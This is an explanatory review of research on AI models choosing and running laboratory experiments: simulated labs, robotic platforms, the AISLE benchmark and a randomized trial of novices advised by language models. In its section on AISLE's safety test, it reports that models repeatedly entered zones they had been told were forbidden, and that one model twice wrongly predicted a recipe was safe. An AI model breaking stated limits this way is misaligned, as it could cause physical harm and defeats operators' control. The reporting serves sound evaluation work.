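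To check how well the copies stand in for a real laboratory, the developers replayed requests from the real records. A model that had only the task description, and so had to invent results, contradicted the record 41% of the time, compared with 2% for the agent with the files and calculation programs. The developers also hid some recorded measurements and had the programs predict them. The median error was 2.5% for conditions outside the range of the remaining data. The copies are therefore fairly reliable near the original experiments, but not for experiments unlike any the laboratory tried.

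In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. A report that falls short on any essential point gets zero. The routes taken by the real laboratories scored 97.8, and the budgets were usually one to three times the cost of those routes. Opus passed no tasks when it had no budget for experiments, so it could not have just remembered or guessed the answers.

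Opus wrote a plan before each run, so we can compare what it knew with what it did. When the plan stated an important decision in full, Opus earned 87% of the points for it, compared with 66% when the plan stated only the general principle and 62% when it didn't mention the decision. Knowing the right step in advance may well help, but easy decisions are also more likely both to appear in a plan and to turn out well. The 62% shows that Opus often worked out what to do as results came in, so a test that graded only its plans would have underrated it.

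Opus also lost points on 11 decisions where it had fully planned the right experiment. In nine of these, it carried out the plan but then misread its results or reported them badly.

Opus scored zero in 16 runs on tasks that needed experiments, and 12 of those failures came from bad choices. In seven it accepted an explanation without testing it, in four it chose a procedure based on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material too soon. The other four failures came from how it read or reported the results.

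In one case, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause. But it never tested the one-microlitre sample transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount. An experienced technician might have distrusted such a small volume from habit, a form of tacit knowledge. Even without that habit, Opus could have seen that its water check did not cover this transfer.

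The failures were rarely due to a shortage of experiments. Only eight of Opus's 21 failed runs had used at least 90% of the experiment budget, and doubling the budget turned just two failures into passes. Opus's failures therefore came more often from poor judgment than from errors in perception. But these tasks rely less on images than BioBasicsBench does, so the balance could differ in a laboratory that depends on microscopy.

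### A year in a simulated greenhouse

Choosing experiments well matters most when they are slow and irreversible. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gives agents one simulated year and four greenhouse compartments. A crop occupies a compartment for 180 days, so there is time for only about two rounds of planting. The agent sets six conditions for each crop, including temperature, carbon dioxide and extra light. Stopping a crop early forfeits the whole harvest. At the end, the agent recommends one set of conditions, which the simulator scores by profit per square metre in three years of weather the agent has not seen.

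The October 2026 study covered 48 sites, each with its own hidden crop characteristics, building and prices. It compared three low-cost models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, with Bayesian optimization. This standard statistical method uses past trials to estimate how the settings affect the result, then tries the settings that look most likely to improve it. The optimizer started from a standard grower's settings, which the models did not have.

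All three models did clearly worse than it. The table gives average profit in euros per square metre when agents could read measurements during the season. The last two columns split each model's shortfall into the part that existed before any experiment and the part that arose because the model improved less during the year.

| Method | Before experiments | After one year | Shortfall at the start | Shortfall from the search |
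|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 29.3 | 33.6 | | |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.4 | 29.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.9 | 28.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.4 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

DeepSeek lost mainly because of its poor starting point, which suggests a lack of knowledge about greenhouses. GLM started almost as well as the optimizer but improved much less over its trials because it used poor judgment in choosing what to try. This distinction between knowledge and judgment is only approximate, because a model with a poor starting point also has more room to improve.

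To test whether the models misread their results, Ding and Feng used other methods to make new recommendations from the evidence in completed campaigns. Even the optimizer's selection procedure gained at most €1.67 per square metre on average from any model's evidence, much less than the overall shortfall. The gain was small because the models had mostly failed to collect evidence of better settings.

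The models also scheduled their trials rigidly, waiting in at least 94% of campaigns for the first crops to finish before planting any new ones, so measurements during the season could not influence the next planting. The optimizer did plant some compartments at mid-season, but it got no benefit from the measurements either, so they may have contained little useful information beyond the final harvest totals.

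Much of the optimizer's success came from domain knowledge. In a trial on eight other sites, an ordinary version without the grower's settings ran a year of experiments and scored €7.30 lower than keeping those settings and running none. The size of the models' shortfall also depends on the simulator. When Ding and Feng assumed that more heat flowed through the side walls on 16 of the sites, DeepSeek's and GLM's shortfalls shrank and MiMo finished slightly ahead of the optimizer.

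A campaign cost 5 to 8 cents in model fees. None of the three models was a frontier model, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Ding and Feng suggest an obvious next test, which is to give an agent the same starting settings as the optimizer.

### When a poor choice costs little

Models older than those in LabBench have still chosen successful experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes to a DNA-cloning protocol made it 79 times more efficient. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that mixtures GPT-5 designed in the project with Ginkgo Bioworks reduced the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40%.

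These successes are consistent with LabBench's results, because each choice mattered much less in the protein project. According to DeepTech, the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, or about 6,000 per round. A bad mixture therefore wasted a tiny fraction of a round, while a bad crop in the simulated greenhouse used about an eighth of the year's capacity.

Both GPT-5 projects also aimed to improve a number, so a measurement could show whether a change had worked even if nobody knew why. The experiment on the cell-killing compounds was instead meant to find out whether NF-κB caused the deaths, and thousands of measurements of dying cells would not have settled that without an experiment that blocked NF-κB.

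## Models operating real laboratory equipment

GPT-5 could test about 6,000 protein mixtures per round only because robots did the pipetting. In a self-driving laboratory, the language model writes text, other software turns that text into movements, and the instrument's readings come back to the model as text. When an experiment fails, it is often hard to tell whether the plan or the machinery was at fault.

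Zhu and Cai describe Coscientist, a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to literature search, code and laboratory automation, and ChemCrow, which gave a language model 18 chemistry tools inside an expert-designed workflow. They also cite a 2025 study of experimental design, operation and analysis, in which a model's skill at answering chemistry questions did not reliably carry over to the laboratory.

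### From a proposal to a measurement

Google's VERID framework, from October 2026, is a good example of how such a laboratory works. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents the wider project, in which agents design molecules and robots test them. Science and Technology Daily's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026) describes the cycle, which has roughly six steps:

1. The agent designs molecules and plans an experiment to test them.
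2. Software turns the plan into commands for a liquid-handling robot, such as which tip to use and how much to move from one well to another.
3. Before a command reaches the robot, VERID checks it against a digital twin, a software copy of the bench that it keeps up to date. The twin tracks the arm's position, the liquid in each well, the reagents and the remaining pipette tips. The check looks for collisions, attempts to suck up air instead of liquid, and containers that don't fit.
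4. The robot carries out the commands while the system saves video and a log of its actions.
5. An instrument measures the result and returns it to the agent.
6. The agent revises its design, and VERID checks the state of the equipment and samples again before the next round.

Translating lab instructions into robot commands is harder than it looks. A technician who reads "mix gently" knows what to do, but a robot needs a volume, a speed and a number of strokes. Language models often omit these details or specify a movement that the arm can't make.

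In one VERID project, an agent searched for molecules that bind myoglobin, a muscle protein. It identified one that seemed better than earlier candidates, but control experiments showed that the molecule did not really recognize myoglobin. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Checking the robot's commands could not have exposed the false hit, because a perfectly executed experiment can still give a misleading result. Google Research reports that its agents eventually found binders for cancer targets with single-digit nanomolar strength, meaning that a few billionths of a mole per litre are enough to occupy half of the target.

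### What the robot did and what the log says

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions a system commands, the conditions the equipment realizes and the conditions the instruments observe. Suppose an agent orders 50 microlitres of a reagent, but an air bubble in the tip reduces the delivery to 40, and a slightly inaccurate sensor reads 42. The command log still shows 50. Many inexpensive pipetting robots have no pressure sensor to detect the bubble, and a digital twin that calculates volumes from the commands would also record 50.

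When a reading changes, the sample may have changed, the measurement may have gone wrong, or the equipment may have drifted. Drift is a gradual or hidden change in equipment that makes earlier measurements misleading. The reading alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

Valid commands can also ruin an experiment without any mechanical fault. A robot might use the same tip for a DNA sample and then for the control that should contain no DNA. Nothing collides and every volume is right, but the control now contains DNA. Catching this error requires knowing what the control is for.

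Xu and colleagues point out that a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower a system's score, so a single score can't show whether the system needs to get better at choosing experiments or at carrying them out. Most tests of AI on laboratory equipment have this problem to some degree.

### Operating instruments and understanding the data

Replacing the equipment with software removes mechanical faults. Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, turned recordings from real physics experiments into virtual instruments. An agent could set a magnetic field or a voltage, and the software would return the corresponding measurement, interpolating between recorded points. In one of the 37 tasks, the agent had to image a chromium oxide surface, count its nine terraces and find the height of the steps between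 them, about 0.454 nanometres.

Ten combinations of model and harness made 1,850 runs. They met 70% to 83% of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the instruments, setting up a series of readings and collecting the data, but only 28% to 46% of the criteria for analysis, such as choosing the right formula and extracting the right quantity. Mistakes in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36% of the criteria they missed, compared with about 1.5% for mistakes in operating the instruments.

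Cai and colleagues then gave the agents clean data and asked only for the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 met 79% of the analysis criteria, up from 46% in the full session, and GPT-5.3-codex at its extra-high setting met 81%, up from 44%. Both models could evidently do much more of the physics than they had done in the full session. The long session may have impaired their analysis, or they may have collected poor data. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it removed the session and replaced the agents' data at the same time. A laboratory could easily test the first explanation by giving an agent's own saved data to a fresh copy of the same model.

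The measurement scores probably overstate the agents' ability with real equipment. The virtual instruments don't drift, most don't add noise, and they lack hysteresis, in which a sample's response depends on what the experimenter did to it earlier. Waiting carries no penalty, so an agent gains nothing by choosing a faster measurement. But both leading models were several months out of date when the results appeared, and newer ones may analyse the data better.

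### AI Scientists' Last Exam

AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), which appeared in November 2026, put models in charge of real laboratory equipment. DeepTech describes its first round in detail. The developers connected seven language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore. The models ran 4,079 experiments in 46,626 minutes of machine time, or about 11 minutes each. Getting the system to work took nine months, according to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026).

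The chemistry was kept simple so that experiments would be cheap, quick and easy to repeat. In the main task, a model received a target colour and had to find a recipe of four to eight components that produced it. Most optimization tasks allowed 12 rounds of experiments. Each laboratory had a digital twin in which a model could try recipes before sending one to the robot. The twin was then corrected using the real results.

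| Task | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four-component recipes | Sydney | 3 of 54 runs met the strict target |
| Four-component recipes | Singapore | 15 runs met the strict target |
| Eight-component recipes | Real equipment | 0 of 54 runs met the strict target |
| Recovery from a hidden pipetting error | Real equipment | 12 of 20 runs recovered |
| Dispensing resin, from thin to thick | Real equipment | Success fell from 86.9% to 32.9% |
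| Inferring acidity constants from spectra | Real equipment | 12 of 18 runs for the best model, 2 of 18 for the worst |
| Reaching a target without entering a forbidden zone | Simulation | 0% of runs passed |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 41.19 out of 100, among the models that completed all the physical tests. In optimization it scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment.

GPT-6 Astra scored even higher in simulated optimization, at 96.53. Neither DeepTech nor 机器之心 gives a physical result for it, so it was probably tested only in simulation. GPT-5.5 dropped from 90.74 in simulation to 16.46 on real equipment, so Astra's score is poor evidence of how it would do in Sydney or Singapore.

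### Why scores fell on real equipment

Several things could explain GPT-5.5's fall. The model may have handled noisy readings badly, the simulation may have been too easy, or the robot may have been unable to meet the target reliably even with the right recipe.

The last possibility is serious when the colour target is strict. Software usually describes a colour by three numbers, so the difference between two colours is a distance in three-dimensional space. If the robot's random error in each dimension were as large as the permitted difference, even a perfect recipe would meet the target in only about 20% of attempts. If the error were half as large, the recipe would meet it in about 74%. Recipes with eight components need more transfers than those with four, and each transfer adds error.

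Results from the two sites provide some evidence that the laboratory mattered. If Singapore also had 54 runs, 28% of them met the strict four-component target, compared with 6% in Sydney. The difference is too large to be luck alone, and the models can't explain it if the same ones were used at both sites. The cause could still be the chemicals or the target colours rather than the robots.

Two simple comparisons would separate GPT-5.5's performance from the equipment's. Running a recipe already known to be right would show how often the robot can meet the target. Giving a standard optimizer the same 12 rounds would show how much a method without a language model could achieve, as it did in the simulated greenhouses. DeepTech reports neither comparison, so the score of 16.46 reflects GPT-5.5 and the equipment together.

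The resin result has the same problem. Thick liquid enters a pipette tip slowly, clings to the wall and leaves late, so a robot tends to deliver too little. A careful operator can compensate by drawing it up slowly and waiting before moving the tip. The success rate across all the models fell from 86.9% to 32.9%, and both their plans and the pipette may have contributed. If a routine tuned by a technician still succeeded 85% of the time with the thickest resin, the models' plans would account for most of the fall, whereas a 35% success rate would mean the models did about as well as the equipment allowed.

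The acidity task seems to have depended more on the model, with successes ranging from 2 to 12 in 18 runs. A substance's acidity constant, or pKa, is the pH at which half of its molecules have given up a proton, and some substances have more than one. Some models failed because their estimates were inaccurate, and others because they reported the wrong number of constants. Equipment noise may still have limited the best model's score.

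### When the pipette starts to drift

AISLE's developers introduced a hidden pipetting error partway through some runs. For example, if a recipe calls for 100 microlitres each of blue and yellow dye, but the blue channel starts to deliver only 80% of what the agent orders, blue makes up 44.4% of the mixture instead of 50%.

An agent can detect this by repeating an old recipe. If each measurement of the blue share has a random error of 1 percentage point, two measurements of the same mixture will typically differ by about 1.4 points, so a gap of 5.6 points is unlikely to be noise. The agent then has to stop using the old data. If it uses only the new measurements, it will order 125 microlitres of blue and get 100. If it averages old and new data, it will conclude that the channel delivers 90%, order 111 microlitres and get 89, so blue will still make up only 47% of the mixture.

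A Claude model made a similar mistake. It repeated an old recipe, found that the result had clearly changed and concluded that the system was in a different state. Yet it kept mixing data from before and after the change in its calculations, and recovered only in the last round. A Kimi model also detected the inconsistency, but attributed it to instability or noise and never recovered. These are failures of the models, because both already had the evidence they needed.

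The pipetting error had a real effect in 20 runs, and the model got back within the target range in 12 of them. It may not have identified the fault in all 12, because an agent that keeps adjusting its recipe after each result may recover without doing so. Such an agent would not account for the error in the next recipe that used the same channel.

DeepTech emphasizes that Gemini, which scored best at optimization on real equipment, failed to recover in any of its three disturbed runs. This is weak evidence that Gemini is worse at recovering than the other models. If each of the seven models had a 60% chance of recovering in each of three runs, there would be a 37% chance that at least one model failed all three.

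Models may have had little chance to learn about such faults, because scientific papers rarely describe experiments that went wrong. Periodic Labs, a company founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, collects data from automated laboratories, including unpublished failures, to improve models.

### Forbidden zones without a faulty machine

AISLE's safety test took place entirely in simulation, so faulty lab equipment cannot explain its results. The developers told each model in advance which zones were forbidden. To pass, a model had to reach the target without ever entering one. No model passed in full. Astra, which had scored 96.53 for optimization, scored 24.98 for safety.

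The strict standard alone doesn't easily explain a pass rate of zero. A model with a 10% chance of a violation in each of 12 rounds would still complete about 28% of its runs without a violation. The models must have broken the rule more often than that, or missed the target in many of the runs where they followed it.

One GLM run ended after the model twice wrongly predicted that a recipe would stay out of the forbidden zone. The first time, it predicted a colour difference of about 1.02 for a new recipe, and the simulator returned 1.97. After an error of nearly a factor of two, GLM should have left a much larger safety margin or chosen a recipe closer to one it had already tried. Instead, it predicted another safe result in the next round and broke the rule again. This calibration failure would have physical consequences if the forbidden result were an overheated flask instead of a colour.

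A check like VERID's can stop a robot from hitting a plate, because the danger is evident from the command itself. It is less useful when the danger depends on what the mixture will do, because someone has to predict that, and GLM's prediction failed.

### What thousands of tests can make up for

GPT-5's protein project with Ginkgo Bioworks cut costs by about 40%, which looks like a counterexample to AISLE's poor results. According to DeepTech, that saving is relative to the best earlier method and applies under the study's conditions.

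The two results are compatible, because a poor choice matters little when a laboratory can run so many tests. The Ginkgo project tested 36,000 mixtures for a single goal, almost nine times the number of experiments in all of AISLE. Suppose that one mixture in 1,000 is good enough. Twelve random tries would find one about 1% of the time, while the 6,000 tries in a single Ginkgo round would find one more than 99% of the time. GPT-5 surely did better than random guessing. A random error in a single well also matters little, as long as a later round repeats the most promising mixtures.

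AISLE also required a result within a narrow range of a fixed target, whereas the protein project only had to beat the previous record, and any further saving improved the result. The protein project is strong evidence that a model can direct real equipment to a useful result. It is weaker evidence of GPT-5's skill in choosing experiments, because measuring that skill would require a comparison with another method that used the same number of tests.

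Anthropic has had a similar success. According to 机器之心, Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After screening, 211 of them went to a wet lab, and 17 met the standard for binding. That 8% success rate is acceptable when a project needs only a few good molecules, but it would be unacceptable if each test used up a patient's only tissue sample. Anthropic cautions that a molecule that binds is still far from a usable antitoxin.

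### Choosing a weight and picking it up

A liquid-handling robot moves along fixed tracks between wells in known positions, but many laboratory tasks need an arm that can find an object, grasp it and respond if it slips. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Labference*, tested this with a simulated robot arm and a balance holding an unlabelled sample. The task is to read the display, calculate how far the sample falls short of the target weight and add the standard weight (10, 20, 50 or 100 grams) that makes up the difference.

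The team tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot arm movements, after training them on 180 demonstrations. It also tested a system in which a GPT model controlled the arm, but the November 2026 report doesn't specify which one.

| System | Runs | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
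| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

The two trained models learned to move the weights but not to choose the one the task needed. A random pick from the four weights would be right 25% of the time, so their results gave no sign that they used the balance's display. In one run, the balance read 170 grams and the target was 180, but π0.5 neatly placed the 100-gram weight on the pan. Given the same numbers, GR00T-N1.5 chose the 50-gram weight.

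When π0.5 chose the right weight, it was about as reliable as the GPT-driven system. Each system chose correctly in ten runs and completed eight of them. With so few runs, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the GPT-driven system's advantage was in choosing the weight rather than handling it. In π0.5's two failures after a correct choice, a poor grip let the weight slip or fall.

The GPT system was also slow, needing about 30 minutes of computing for each trial, compared with about 50 seconds of movement. The simulation paused during computing, so the delay didn't affect the result. On a real bench, a sample could evaporate or a reaction could finish in that time. An obvious remedy is to have a general model choose the weight and a trained arm controller move it. The team plans to test such a system but has no results yet.

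### What people still repair

Even the more successful systems leave a lot of work to people. Google describes VERID as a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and watch the robot. In the system that Cai and colleagues built for real instruments, a scientist must approve each command that changes a setting, unless someone turns this protection off. It was off during the benchmark, which was harmless because the instruments were virtual. The system does not cover risky operations, such as warming and cooling a cryostat (a container that keeps samples extremely cold).

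People also deal with much of what goes wrong physically. A robot without suitable sensors can't tell that a tip is missing or that a bubble has reduced a dose, and one that detects the fault may be unable to fix it. Someone has to clear blockages, recalibrate pipettes and decide which earlier results are still usable. A better language model couldn't do the physical work, such as picking up a weight that has rolled off the bench, but it could help decide which results to keep, as Claude's and Kimi's mistakes in AISLE show.

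Xu and colleagues assess the whole system, including human decisions and actions, so that a label like "autonomous" doesn't hide who handles recovery and confirmation. Every success rate in this field would be more useful with a count of human interventions per 100 experiments. A laboratory that completes 95% of its runs because a technician intervenes in one in three has a different problem from one that completes 60% unattended.

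Better models will not remove all of these limits. Zhu and Cai note that language models add flexible planning to a laboratory but are still subject to its engineering requirements. Some laboratories connect many instruments but can perform only a narrow set of movements, while others have dexterous robots that are difficult to connect to an agent. In the first kind of laboratory, an agent may identify the right experiment but have no machine that can perform it.

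## Models advising people at the bench

When a laboratory has no machine for an experiment, a person can carry it out and ask a model for advice. The person moves the liquids, so of the five parts of hands-on execution, the model mainly has to read the evidence, choose the next step and give exact instructions. But the person has to understand the advice, notice when it is wrong and have the skill to follow it.

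### What instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how and may even be wrong about how they do it. Recognition also depends on tacit knowledge. A medical student can memorize the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it to patients.

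Teachers do pass on skills, mostly by talking, but Polanyi argues that their instructions always leave a gap, which learners have to close by their own effort. Those who do have discovered something that the teacher could not tell them.

The best-known laboratory example is a laser that the sociologist Harry Collins studied in the early 1970s. Journals contained good instructions for building it, but Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody got one to work without having spent time in a laboratory that had a working laser. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode, while those with only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

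By this argument, a language model can't give novices the tacit knowledge they need for laboratory work, because nobody can put that knowledge into words and a model offers little except words.

The weak point is the claim that nobody can put tacit knowledge into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, points out that the early builders copied the short wire without knowing that it mattered, so they may not have had any knowledge of it to pass on. Once somebody understood the problem, they could explain it in a single sentence.

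In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later called tacit knowledge relational if people could describe it but haven't made the effort, somatic if it depends on what the body can do, and collective if it belongs to a community. The short wire seems to be relational, and a model that has learned from enough laboratory writing could well mention it. Keeping one's balance is somatic, so a novice can't learn it from text but can learn it by practising. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that basic manual techniques take weeks to learn without supervision, while diagnosing failures that no manual covers takes years of experience.

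A more modest version of the argument still holds despite this criticism. Text can't replace practice, so a model's advice should help most with decisions people can make on paper and least with manual skill. A large trial partly tests this prediction.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biological risks, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of these, 77 could use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five molecular biology tasks. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose suitable materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people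 who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so, and five without. The table combines this result with the rates for individual tasks, which come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

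| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, which is a significant difference. The group with language models also succeeded about six days sooner.

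This is roughly the opposite of what the argument about tacit knowledge predicts. Growing cells requires sterile handling and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Cloning starts with choices that a person can make at a desk, yet the models gave no advantage there. More than half of the internet group also grew cells without a mentor, so this kind of tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than the organisers had expected.

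The participants' opinions give Polanyi's view some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

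### What the trial could and couldn't detect

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. The 95% confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If language models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

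Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, about 19% without language models and 40% with them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result. The median forecasts were also too high, at 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with language models. The virologists surveyed did worst, with 30% and 40%, so knowing the work well may make it hard to predict how a beginner will do.

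After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models therefore probably gave a modest benefit rather than a very large one.

They also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found the group with language models ahead on 21 of them. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few capable participants can put their group ahead on a series of steps.

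The sample and setting also limit the conclusions. All the participants came from the Boston area, and four-fifths were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, but few had much laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory that somebody else had stocked. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who would have to set up a laboratory themselves, and none about trained biologists.

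### Wrong materials and wrong methods

A low success rate could mean that participants did the lab work badly or that they followed bad advice. To find out which, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) published the results in November in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

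They concentrated on the cloning task, in which 60 people in the language-model group got far enough to request materials. The notebooks showed that in their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the right materials with the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded, however good their manual skills. The original analysis made the failures look like a lack of manual skill, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials and only 12 succeeded. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

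Of the 29 people who chose the right materials and method, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say that success in the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%. But the other 17 still failed, so manual difficulties, or at least problems other than these two choices, remained common.

The 41% could be too high or too low. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or better at biology, in which case the other 31 would have done worse at the bench even with perfect advice. But some of the 29 may have wasted weeks on the wrong materials before their last attempt, and might have succeeded with more time.

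If the other 31 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task, raising the group's success rate from 16% to 32%. Correct advice on the two choices could thus have roughly doubled success on this task, though the gain would probably have been somewhat smaller if the people who chose correctly were also more skilled.

Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials, but that novices with and without a model requested the right ones at similar rates. Novices without a model evidently made many of the same mistakes. Bad advice is therefore a better explanation for why the models gave no advantage in cloning than for why so many people failed at it.

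Verifying the advice was also left to these novices, who had little chance of catching the errors. An experienced biologist may see at once that a recommended material doesn't fit the plan, but a beginner finds out only when the experiment fails, and even then can't easily tell whether bad advice or poor pipetting was the cause.

### Better advice and better results

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. The second improvement matters because beginners often don't know which details to include. Both changes make a larger benefit in a new trial more likely, but no published trial of this kind has yet tested the new advice with novices doing lab work.

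Participants had to complete all three core tasks to finish, so correct advice on cloning alone would not be enough. Only 18% of the group with language models completed the third task. Even if better advice doubled the share who completed all three, from about 5% to 10%, another trial with 153 people would probably be too small to detect the difference.

People also have to get the good advice out of the model. In the trial, 40% of participants with language models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Those who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the others. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, a co-author stresses that the trial measured the models in combination with the participants' skill in using them.

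In a computer-based study, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. Yet the models often scored higher by themselves than the novices who were using them. The novices therefore missed some of the benefit of the models' ability, even though the questions required no laboratory work.

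Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. METR's article therefore proposes about two such trials a year, to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. MATS's *Active Site*, a page from a research training programme, mentions a 2026 study with novices whose results are not yet public. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry's survey expected only 7% of people with language models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. They made that forecast before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure began with wrong choices.

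### Scientists carrying out GPT-5's suggestions

In OpenAI's cloning experiment from December 2025, trained scientists did the bench work, and GPT-5 had to make a working procedure more efficient. For one stage of the procedure, the model proposed eight to ten variants in each of five rounds. The scientists tested them, and the best results went into the next prompt. Apart from answering the model's questions, nobody guided it. For the other stage, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single round.

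The best change to the first stage made it 2.6 times as efficient, and the best change to the second made it 36 times as efficient. Together they produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from the second stage, through a simple change in how to handle the cells. Scientists usually avoid such handling because they consider the cells too fragile, but the cells tolerated it, so the unwritten habits of the trade had probably hindered an improvement.

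The scientists measured each variant only once in the five early rounds, which tends to exaggerate the gains of the best ones. If all 44 variants in those rounds had been exactly as good as the original procedure, and random error in a single measurement was typically 30%, the best one would still have looked about 65% better. Many of the gains shrank when the scientists retested the eight most promising reactions. The final improvements held up in three independent repeats, so this effect does not explain the 79-fold figure.

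OpenAI acknowledges that the gains are specific to its set-up, and it doesn't expect the new reaction from the first stage to replace the simpler standard one for most purposes. The experiment also had no control group of scientists trying the same number of variants without GPT-5, who might have found some of the improvement themselves. The results therefore show that the model had valuable ideas, but not how much those ideas add to a trained scientist's own.

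The difference from the Active Site trial can't be due only to better models, because the novices also had GPT-5 in their last two weeks. A more likely reason is that a bad suggestion did the scientists little harm, as in the protein project with Ginkgo Bioworks, whereas a novice who followed one could fail the whole task without learning why. The scientists also knew how to do everything the instructions left out. When a robot carried out one of the improved versions, it achieved nearly the same relative gain as the scientists but produced only about a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI attributes the lower count partly to the finer points of handling cells.

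A randomised trial with experienced scientists would show how much they gain from a model's advice. METR calls for pilot studies of this kind in its article, but expects them to be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for a procedure that others have already carried out successfully.

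## What the three weaknesses mean for scientific use

About half of the novices who reached the cloning task with a language model's help used a wrong material or method, so their experiments could not have worked however carefully they pipetted. Similar mistakes can happen at many steps of a research project. How much harm they do depends on whether anyone checks, whether the model's stated confidence shows where to check, and how much time and material a failed attempt uses up in the laboratory.

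### Twenty steps, each right 95% of the time

Suppose a project has 20 steps, from finding the data to interpreting the last measurement, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a checker catches four in five errors and somebody repairs them, only 1% of the steps stay wrong, and the chance rises to

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that a single uncorrected error ruins the result, that every repair works and that the checker leaves correct steps alone. None of these assumptions fully holds in real projects. Some errors are harmless, so 36% is too pessimistic. Errors also cluster, since an agent that misunderstands the question will probably get several steps wrong. In the extreme case, where one project in 20 goes wrong at every step and the others go right throughout, 95% of projects succeed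 without any checks. But the 82% falls to 54% if half the repairs fail, and to 67% if all the repairs work but the checker spoils 1% of the correct steps.

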